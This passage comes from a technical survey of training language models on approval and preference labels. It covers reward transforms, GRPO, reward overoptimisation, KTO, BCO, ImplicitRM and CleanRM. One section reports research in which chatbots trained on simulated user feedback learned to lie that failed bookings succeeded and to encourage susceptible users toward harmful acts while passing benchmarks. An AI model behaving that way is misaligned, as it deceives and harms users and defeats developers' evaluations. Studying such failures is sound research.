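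One remedy, IPO, uses the probability of preference as the reward. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the general form, in which the reward is any non-decreasing function of that probability. Choosing the log-odds gives standard RLHF and DPO, while leaving the probability unchanged gives IPO. Because IPO's reward lies between 0 and 1, it can multiply the odds between two answers by at most exp(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5.

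If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate p and β is 1, training multiplies each answer's old probability by p. This gives the same result as sampling answers from the reference policy, showing each one to a random rater and keeping only those the rater approves. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) takes this as the goal of training. To reach it, a developer who trained the reward model with cross-entropy must convert the score r into log σ(r) before using it as the reward. With β at 1, a rise in approval from 99% to 99.9% then multiplies an answer's probability by 1.01, instead of the 10 that results from using r directly.

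This conversion moves the sensitivity to the other end of the scale, where a few approvals decide between answers that almost everyone rejects. It also isn't right for every purpose. If one rater in a hundred disapproves of a drug dose because they noticed a dangerous error, a developer may want that label to count heavily. If the rater chose the label by mistake, log-odds amplify noise. The approval rate can't distinguish these cases because it is 99% in both.

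Wang and colleagues tested the conversion on comparison data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so they defined a good answer as one that beats a reference answer with score r_ref, and used log σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. At every KL divergence they compared, policies trained on the converted reward won more often against the starting model than policies trained on the raw score. They also made less use of two shortcuts that the reward models favoured, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Neither subtracting the reference score nor applying the log-sigmoid helped on its own. Other language models judged the answers,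 so the experiment does not show which ones people would prefer.

Gans (2026) gives an economic argument in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* for fitting plain probabilities and applying preferences afterwards. Weighting approvals and disapprovals differently during training can make a model learn fewer distinctions, which later correction cannot restore. Gans proves that unweighted training is at least as good for any later decision, provided that the weighting lowers the benefit of learning more, which only some weights do. A developer following this advice would estimate approval rates first and then choose among the columns of the table.

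### Standardising rewards within a group

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and replaces each reward rᵢ with an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Differences between prompts in the spread of rewards therefore have no effect, even when they reflect real differences in how much the choice of answer matters. Two answers with approval rates of 51% and 50% get the same advantages as two with rates of 90% and 10%.

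Vojnovic and Yun (2025) work out where this training settles in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as replacing β with β times the standard deviation. As the policy concentrates on one answer, its rewards vary less, and the penalty weakens. GRPO's penalty term also behaves like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one, so the exponential formula no longer applies. In large groups, the settled policy satisfies

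π(y) = π_ref(y)/[1 − (r(y) − m)/(β·sd)],

where m and sd are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the trained policy itself.

When a prompt has only two possible answers, each with a fixed score, the size of the gap between the scores cancels out of this equation. If β is 0.5 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the better answer ends up with probability 0.95 for all three rewards in every row of the table above. With groups of two answers, that probability is 0.81.

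The choice of reward matters again once a group contains three different scores. For answers with approval rates of 50%, 90% and 99%, using the rate as the reward gives advantages of −1.39, 0.49 and 0.91, so training raises the probability of the middle answer. Using the log-odds gives advantages of −1.21, −0.04 and 1.24, so training slightly lowers that probability.

A developer can also subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun show that this variant, with the usual KL penalty, leads to much the same policy as standard RLHF. The policy then depends on the size of each reward gap and on the spread of rewards for each prompt.

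### Adding several reward models

Developers rarely train on approval alone. They usually add scores for safety, accuracy or format, each with its own weight, as Meta did with its heart reactions. Rescaling the approval score is then no longer equivalent to changing β, because β divides the whole sum. The scale instead determines how heavily approval counts relative to the other scores.

Suppose the reward is the log-odds of approval, plus 1 if the answer is accurate. If a flattering but inaccurate answer has log-odds 0.7 higher than an accurate one, the accurate answer has the higher total. If raters became twice as consistent, the gap would grow to 1.4 and the inaccurate answer would have the higher total, even though raters valued flattery no more than before. Using approval rates instead of log-odds can also change which answer has the higher total. If an accurate answer has 99% approval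 and an inaccurate one has 99.9%, their totals are 5.6 and 6.9 with log-odds, but 1.99 and 0.999 with rates.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a mismatch in scale in a system that adds yes-or-no scores from a checklist to the unbounded scores of a reward model. The paper's remedy is to sample many answers from the policy before reinforcement learning starts, use them to put all the scores on a common scale, and keep that scale fixed during training.

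GRPO standardises only the total reward, so components that vary more still have more influence on training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when a component is uncorrelated with the others, its correlation with the advantage in large groups is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has little effect on training.

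Ichihara and colleagues also trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. A language-model judge preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one only 36% of the time. When the team standardised each reward separately before adding them, the figure rose to 69%.

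Standardising each reward separately still makes one standard deviation of either reward within the group count equally. Suppose the answers to a harmless question have safety scores between 0.98 and 0.99 and approval rates between 10% and 90%. A 0.01 difference in safety then counts about as much as an 80-percentage-point difference in approval, even if the safety difference is only noise in the safety model.

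In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardise each reward separately, and they report that weights alone often fail to enforce priorities. If one goal is much easier than another, the policy tends to optimise the easier one even when it has less weight. They had more success granting the easier reward only if the harder one reached a set level. With approval labels, an answer would earn the approval reward only if it passed an accuracy check.

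*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum of rewards but changes the number GRPO divides it by, using correlations between the rewards instead of their variances. In the paper's worked example, one large-scale reward supplies 91% of the variance that GRPO would divide by. The change improved average scores on four coding benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO. But CorrGRPO still divides the sums for all answers in a group by the same number, so the developer's trade-off between rewards is unchanged and still depends on their scales.

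Wang and colleagues' log-probabilities can be added to combine rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two judgments are independent for a given answer, the sum is the log-probability that the answer is good in both respects. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good in each respect, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the raw scores, which are log-odds, gives both answers the same total. But their chances of being good in both respects are 81% and 45%, so the summed log-probabilities favour the first by a factor of 1.8 when β is 1. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. The sum does depend on the threshold for "good" on each property, which cancelled out for a single log-odds reward.

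### Optimisation beyond the labelled answers

Developers penalise departures from the reference policy because the reward model is unreliable far from the labelled answers, but the penalty can be too weak.

Suppose the reference policy writes a strange kind of answer once in 10,000 times, so a set of 10,000 labels on answers sampled from it would contain about one. The strange answer's true log-odds of approval are −2, but the reward model scores it 6. All other answers have a true score of 1, which the model predicts correctly. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the strange answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 69%. The average learned reward rises from 1 to 4.4, while the average true reward falls from 1 to −1.1. With β at 1, the strange answer's probability would rise only to 1.5%.

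Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took the place of the human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to these labels. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

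d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

More labels led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. They also show that the gold score would not fall if the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing higher proxy scores would then still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score. The fall must come from another kind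 of error, such as overrating the strange answer above.

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

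One remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how far a given number of labels can take a policy in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation v, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, the average true reward can rise by at most

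v · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The labels give no information about answers that nobody compared, so the policy's expected reward from those is only average. The policy can gain only by choosing well among the compared answers. There are at most 2M of these, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If v and p are both 1, the limit is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. The same argument applies to approval labels, with M in place of 2M because each label covers one answer. The formula also suggests that K should grow with log(pM), since a larger divergence cannot raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

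Real reward models generalise between similar answers, which the independence assumption mostly rules out, so Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in experiments. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and they fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. Growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted much worse. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy.

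These experiments only select or reweight answers that the reference policy actually wrote. Reinforcement learning can lead a policy to write answers that would almost never appear in such a sample, and the route it takes may matter as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines training in which the developer repeatedly replaces the reference policy with the current one. After k rounds, the exponential formula gives

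π_k(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(k·r(y)/β),

the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the experiments, the two procedures did reach similar learned rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with the repeated replacements. The paper attributes the difference to the dynamics of training, which the formula for the optimum leaves out.

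## Experiments on language models with constructed labels

Nobody knows the true approval rate of a real answer, so researchers usually test methods on data where they have defined the true labels themselves. They start with a dataset of scored answers, or of answer pairs with a marked winner. They turn the scores or pairs into approval labels, flip or hide some of them, train a reward model on the altered set, and compare its predictions with the original labels. For example, UltraFeedback contains answers to about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10. A researcher can count every score above a cut-off as an approval, flip a fifth of the labels, and check how well a reward model trained on the altered labels predicts the original ones.

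### KTO

Some methods train the policy directly on approval labels, as DPO does on pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, named after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

r = log[π(y given x)/π_ref(y given x)],

which measures how much more probable training has made the answer. Let z₀ be the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy on that prompt. The loss is

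λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the label is an approval,

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))] if it is a disapproval.

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how heavily approvals and disapprovals count, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. With both weights at 1, β at 0.1, r at 20 and z₀ at 5, the loss is 0.18 for an approval and 0.82 for a disapproval.

The divergence z₀ is also the average of r over answers that the current policy writes. Making an approved answer more probable therefore does not improve the training objective if r rises by the same amount, on average, for the policy's answers. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the training batch. They pair the first prompt with the second answer, the second prompt with the third answer and so on, average r over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They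 use the same estimate for every example in the batch.

This reference point replaces the approval threshold, which the developer doesn't know. It is a rough substitute because it depends only on the two models, so for a given policy, z₀ would be the same even if the raters were much stricter. Because each batch shares one estimate, z₀ also cannot reflect differences in strictness between medical questions and limericks.

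KTO also extracts different information from the labels than cross-entropy does. Hold z₀ fixed, set both weights to 1 and write z for β(r − z₀). An answer with approval rate p then has an average loss of

p(1 − σ(z)) + (1 − p)σ(z) = p + (1 − 2p)σ(z).

The loss keeps falling as z rises if p is above one half, whether p is 60% or 99%, and as z drops if p is below one half. It therefore has no minimum at the log-odds of approval, and an ideal fit would show only whether p is above or below one half. In practice, some information about the size of p survives because training stops early, the answers to a prompt compete for probability, and the loss pushes z up more strongly for an answer with 99% approval than for one with 60%.

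With other weights, the dividing line moves from 50% to λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the approvals 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the disapprovals. If there is one approval for every ten disapprovals, this means a λ_D of 10 to 15 and a λ_U of 1, which puts the line between 9% and 6%. The average approval rate in the data is also 9%, so KTO with these weights raises the probability of answers whose approval rate is about average or higher.

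The flat ends of the curve also determine how KTO treats labels that look wrong. The table shows how strongly an approved answer pulls on z under KTO compared with cross-entropy.

| z for an approved answer | Pull under KTO | Pull under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

When someone approves an answer to which the policy assigns a very low probability, cross-entropy gives a large gradient and KTO gives a gradient near zero. This makes KTO less sensitive to mistaken labels, but it also causes underfitting when the label is right and the answer is merely hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on comparisons with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO to do better when there is more of either.

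*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024) tested KTO on comparison data, counting the winner of each pair as an approval and the loser as a disapproval, an assumption the paper calls naive. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against good answers from the dataset. KTO alone did better than DPO alone for Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion. There was no significant difference for the Pythia models, which are mostly smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO.

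Splitting pairs might give KTO an advantage, because every approved answer has a disapproved counterpart to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues checked this by keeping only one answer per prompt. KTO's GSM8K score fell to 50.0, still well above DPO's. In a second test, on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO won 63% of its matches with one answer per prompt, and DPO won 60% with full pairs. The 90% intervals extend nearly four points either way and overlap, but KTO used 72% less data. Ethayarajh and colleagues also discarded 90% of the approved answers for one Llama model and raised λ_D to compensate, and KTO still matched or beat DPO.

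These checks remove the pairs, but the labels still come from comparing two answers. A person with a fixed standard may approve both answers to an easy prompt and neither answer to a hard one. In split pairs, each answer is labeled by comparison with the other, so exactly half of the answers to every prompt are approved. Keeping one answer from each pair at random changes that share only by chance.

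### BCO

In a deployed product, approvals and disapprovals tend to come from different prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, its approvals come mostly from writing requests and its disapprovals from coding requests. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces BCO, a method designed for this case. BCO trains the policy as a classifier with a cross-entropy loss, using β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the score.

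The method starts from an inequality. Let r₁ be the score of an approved answer and r₂ that of a disapproved one. For any number δ,

−log σ(r₁ − r₂) < −log σ(r₁ − δ) − log σ(δ − r₂).

The left side is the DPO loss for the pair, and the right side is the cross-entropy of two separate labels with δ as the threshold. Lowering the right side therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, though the two sides need not have the same minimum. If the approved answer scores 3 and the disapproved answer scores 1, the DPO loss is 0.13. The cross-entropy is 1.36 if δ is 0, but 0.63 if δ is 2, halfway between the scores. BCO sets δ halfway between the average score of all approved answers and that of all disapproved answers, and updates it during training.

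Using one δ for all prompts still generally prevents the policy from satisfying every label at once. Satisfying them all would require each score minus δ to equal the answer's log-odds of approval. But the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must also add up to 1, and meeting both conditions generally requires a different δ for each prompt.

BCO's other correction reduces this mismatch. A small classifier estimates from the prompt alone the chance that the prompt came from the approved set. BCO then weights each disapproval by that chance divided by the chance that the prompt came from the disapproved set. Suppose users approve 20 of 100 coding answers and 80 of 100 writing answers. A disapproval of a coding answer gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a disapproval of a writing answer gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Approvals and disapprovals then have equal total weight within each kind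 of prompt.

The weights subtract the prompt's usual log-odds of approval from each answer's log-odds. A coding answer with 50% approval has log-odds of 0, but its corrected score is 1.39 because only 20% of coding answers get approved. A writing answer with 50% approval gets a corrected score of −1.39. This removes the unknown threshold, but also any real difference in quality between the coding and writing answers. The subtraction doesn't change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

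Jung and colleagues tested BCO on UltraFeedback, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. They made three datasets, each containing one chatbot's answers, and trained two base models on each. The prompt weights improved the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, in all six cases. For the smaller base model, with 1.6 billion parameters, win rates against GPT-3.5's answers were 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the weights and 16.2% with both. KTO did not improve this model on two of the three datasets.

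In a harsher test, one task supplied most of the approvals and another most of the disapprovals. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of label, KTO and the unweighted version of BCO made the model worse at the mostly disapproved task, while weighted BCO made it better. The evidence for BCO's particular weights is weaker, because reweighting the approvals instead of the disapprovals worked best on one dataset but did worse than no weights on another.

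The two teams' results also conflict on which loss works better. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with its logarithm, which turns the loss into cross-entropy around z₀, the GSM8K score dropped from 53.5 to 42.5. Jung and colleagues found that cross-entropy around their midpoint beat DPO in two of four tests on ordinary pairs, while KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on one of the two datasets. Different reference points and measures may explain part of this, since one team counted correct mathematics answers and the other asked GPT-4 which answer was better. The learning rate may also contribute, because Jung and colleagues used the same rate for all methods, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best with two to ten times the rate that suits DPO.

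### A classifier in place of Bradley-Terry

A separate reward model can also learn from preference pairs split into individual answers. Sun and colleagues, who argue that a reward model only has to order answers correctly, labeled every winner 1 and every loser 0. They then trained an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time as input, and used its log-odds as the reward.

Such a classifier estimates how often an answer beats a typical opponent. The opponent's quality acts as the approval threshold, so pooling many opponents compresses the scores, as pooling strict and lenient raters does. Pooling doesn't change the order of the answers to a prompt as long as they all face the same mix of opponents.

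Sun and colleagues did more than 12,000 runs on two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models as simulated annotators and added random errors, which were more frequent when two answers had similar scores. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model and two kinds of classifier to these labels, used each to pick the best of 500 answers, and scored the chosen answers with the annotator model. With 40,000 comparisons, they varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong, and the classifiers' results worsened less as errors became more common. Because picking the best of 500 answers depends only on the order of the scores, the runs do not show how the compressed scores would perform in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

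Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotator compare answers to different prompts. One model's answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so the annotator makes many mistakes when comparing them. In one of their calculations, 67% of labels on same-prompt pairs match the true order. If the variance in average quality across prompts were three times the variance within a prompt, 78% of labels on pairs from different prompts would be correct. In the experiments, reward models trained on pairs from different prompts picked better answers, with the largest gains when answers to the same prompt were similar.

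Comparing answers to different prompts would also supply the common level that comparisons within a single prompt lack. The simulated annotator can compare a limerick with advice about chest pain because it has a score for every answer, but a person might have no stable opinion about which is better.

### ImplicitRM

Two experiments from 2026 test corrections for missing and wrong labels. The first, on missing labels, uses ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues designed for records of clicks and copies. ImplicitRM fits one network to approval and another to the probability that a user gives feedback, and it sorts the records into four hidden groups.

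| Group | Approves of the answer | Inclined to leave feedback | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Silence |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Silence |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Silence |

A copied answer belongs to the first group for certain. A silent record could belong to any of the other three, and the current estimates divide it among them. Let a be the estimated approval rate and e the estimated propensity. The probability that a silent user approves is then

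a(1 − e)/(1 − ae).

If a is 0.6 and e is 0.2, this is 0.48/0.88, or about 55%. ImplicitRM therefore counts the silent record as 0.55 of an approval and 0.45 of a disapproval. It trains the approval network on these fractions by cross-entropy, trains the propensity network on the corresponding fractions for activity, and then recomputes both sets of fractions with the new estimates.

Wang and colleagues prove that the approval network's loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss under the true preferences, if the group probabilities are already correct. But the two networks produce these probabilities while they are still being trained. Suppose users copy 12% of answers of some kind. With a at 0.6 and e at 0.2, each copied answer counts as one approval and each uncopied answer as 0.55, so the average is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.55 = 0.60, the same as the starting estimate of a. With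 a at 0.3 and e at 0.4, the average is 0.30, again the same as the starting estimate. Every pair of values with a product of 0.12 reproduces itself in this way, so repeating the procedure cannot correct a wrong starting pair with that product.

The losses also treat the two networks alike. If both had the same design and starting weights, they would receive identical updates, and each would settle at the square root of the copy rate, here 0.35. Different random starting weights can separate them, but these contain no information about which factor is approval. The method also adds a small constant to each group's share, which slightly favours equal values of a and e. Recovering the true group probabilities would require one of the assumptions that separate approval from propensity, which would have to come from outside the objective.

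Even so, ImplicitRM did well in the experiments. Wang and colleagues used three datasets: UltraFeedback; HelpSteer, which has about 37,000 answers with human ratings of helpfulness; and PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades the severity of harm in over 30,000 dialogues. They converted the scores to approve or disapprove labels and hid some approvals at random, with probabilities that depended on the true preference. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

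| Dataset | Silence treated as disapproval | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

R² depends on the level of the predictions as well as their order. Suppose half of all answers deserve approval and users record half of those approvals. A reward model that fits the records perfectly predicts 0.5 for every good answer and 0 for every bad one. It ranks the answers perfectly, but its R² is only 0.5. Doubling its predictions would raise R² to 1. Some of ImplicitRM's improvement may come from a similar correction to the level of its predictions. If the simulated propensity depended only on whether the user approved, every approved answer had the same chance of being copied, and the observed rates already ranked the answers correctly. Simulating the harder case,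 in which users copy useful code but rarely copy a comforting reply, would require propensities that vary among approved answers.

Wang and colleagues offer an ablation as evidence that the propensity network matters. When they froze it, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. But a frozen network keeps its untrained guesses, so the drop may show that those guesses were too high or too low overall. Both networks also take their features from an existing reward model, which had learned to tell good answers from bad ones before it received any of these labels.

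Wang and colleagues also trained policies on PKU-SafeRLHF with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that is unaffected by multiplying all rewards for a prompt by the same positive constant. Another language model judged how safely each policy answered harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. A seven-billion-parameter policy scored 0.838 with the naive reward model, 0.906 with the best earlier method and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. Rescaling the rewards would not explain this gain, so in this simulation ImplicitRM probably improved their order or relative spacing.

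### CleanRM

Wrong labels are the subject of CleanRM, the method from Pan and colleagues that uses a small clean set to estimate each answer's flip rates. A network guesses μ and ν for every answer, and the method converts each noisy label, written as 1 or 0, into

(label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

Under squared error, the corrected loss amounts to training on these values. CleanRM then uses optimal transport to compare the noisy answers and their converted labels with the clean answers and their labels. Optimal transport matches one collection of points to another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Here, two records are further apart if their answers differ in content or if their labels differ. Training adjusts the guessed flip rates to reduce the total distance. For example, if flattering answers have many approvals in the noisy data but few in the clean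 data, the network can reduce the distance by raising ν for flattering answers. The reward model then learns from the corrected loss with these rates.

Unlike ImplicitRM, this method has some information about which answers truly deserve approval. Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated flip rates approach the true ones under several assumptions. The main one is that, near almost every answer, the clean set contains both answers that deserve approval and answers that don't. The proof also uses the average label that good or bad answers of each kind would receive, but the training procedure usually has only one label per answer, so experiments are needed to tell whether the method works with so few labels.

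Pan and colleagues used the same three datasets as Wang and colleagues, reserved 5% of the training labels as clean and corrupted the rest. They used a reward model trained on the original labels to set the probability that each label would flip. They left the test labels clean. The table again gives R².

| Dataset | Naive training | Best method without clean labels | Best other method with clean labels | CleanRM |
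|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, naive training predicted the true labels less accurately than always guessing their average would have. The best method without clean labels closed about nine tenths of the gap between naive training and CleanRM, which uses them. Such methods must rely on other assumptions about the noise, and these seem to have fitted this simulation fairly well. CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets.

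When Pan and colleagues replaced the separate flip rates for each answer with a single rate for all answers and both directions, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. They did not compare their results with those of a reward model trained only on the reserved labels. Such a baseline might do well, because the reserved 5% is up to about 1,800 labels on HelpSteer and these methods also build on an existing reward model. Without it, one can't tell how much the noisy 95% contributed.

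Pan and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO on the resulting rewards. A language model judged the policies' answers to three sets of adversarial prompts as safe or unsafe, and higher scores mean safer answers.

| Policy and test | Naive training | Best earlier method tested | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
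| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

A better reward model led to a safer policy in all six cases. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused all requests would have scored 1. The safety scores therefore do not show whether the policies remained helpful on ordinary requests.

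### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

The experiments with ImplicitRM and CleanRM measure how well a method recovers the truth. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) left the misleading labels uncorrected and examined what the policy learned from them. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, talk to simulated users. The same model played the users and supplied their approvals and disapprovals, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini gave the feedback. They then trained the chatbot with KTO on the clearest approvals and disapprovals, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process.

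In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user and the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to disapprove if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot exploited what the user could not see, often claiming that the booking had succeeded or trying to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot had almost never encouraged such users before, but it learned to do so within a few rounds.

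Few real therapy users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users susceptible. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It also did this when the background text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

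The optimum under the KL penalty helps to explain why a small share is enough. The best policy for a prompt depends on the rewards for answers to that prompt, not on how often the prompt occurs. The prompt includes a description of the user, so if the chatbot can recognise susceptible users, the approvals of the other 98% give it no reason to treat this group well. The chatbot could still fail to learn to treat them differently if the training data contained too few examples of them, but 2% was enough in this experiment.

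Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training set, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter missed more often.

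Public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not reliably reveal the problem. Scores often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot's scores did not differ from the original's. The added safety data improved some scores even where the harmful behaviour remained. A benchmark without prompts from recognisably susceptible users cannot detect behaviour that appears only with them.

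The experiment had no real users. Williams and colleagues chose which users would reward harm. In one of their four settings, which they call unrealistic, users have a good experience after following harmful advice. The results show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small group of such users, but not how large that group is in a real product.

### The constructed truth

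Reducing scores to approve or disapprove gives every answer a single correct label, so each answer's true approval rate is either 0 or 1 before the experimenter adds noise. CleanRM's test therefore shows whether the method can correct labeling errors when people share a standard, but not how it would handle an answer that 60% of people sincerely like and 40% dislike.

In UltraFeedback, the single correct label depends on which side of a cut-off GPT-4's score falls. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, a method that recovers its labels perfectly also learns to overrate them, and gets a higher R² for doing so. Using another language model to judge the trained policy may not expose the error, because that model could have the same bias.

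The noise that experimenters add also follows a rule. In CleanRM's test, a reward model set the flip rates, so a similar network could learn the noise pattern from the text. Human labelers' mistakes may depend on things the text doesn't show, such as how hurried they were or what they already believed.

Clean labels are also easier to interpret in an experiment. Pan and colleagues took their clean and noisy labels from the same source, so every difference between the two was an error they had added. A developer would have to pay experts for the clean labels and take the noisy ones from users. If experts approve 20% of flattering answers and users approve 59%, CleanRM would treat the difference as user error. But some users may have missed a factual error, and others may have noticed it and liked the answer anyway. Finding out how common each case is requires asking the same users to judge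 the same answers again after they check the facts.

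## Experiments with people training agents

When people train an agent themselves, they decide what each label means as they watch it learn, whereas in experiments with constructed labels the researcher decides. Suppose a dog in a simple computer game is learning to follow a path to a house, and its trainer presses +1 after it takes a step along the path. The trainer could mean that the step is worth a point, that it will lead to a good outcome, that it was the correct step, or that it was better than what the dog usually does. Researchers have built algorithms on each of these interpretations, and the algorithms can learn different behaviour from the same labels.

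### Four readings of +1

If praise is a reward, the dog should collect as much of it as possible over the whole run. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. When a step brings feedback f and leads to state s′, the method makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[f + γ·V(s′)].

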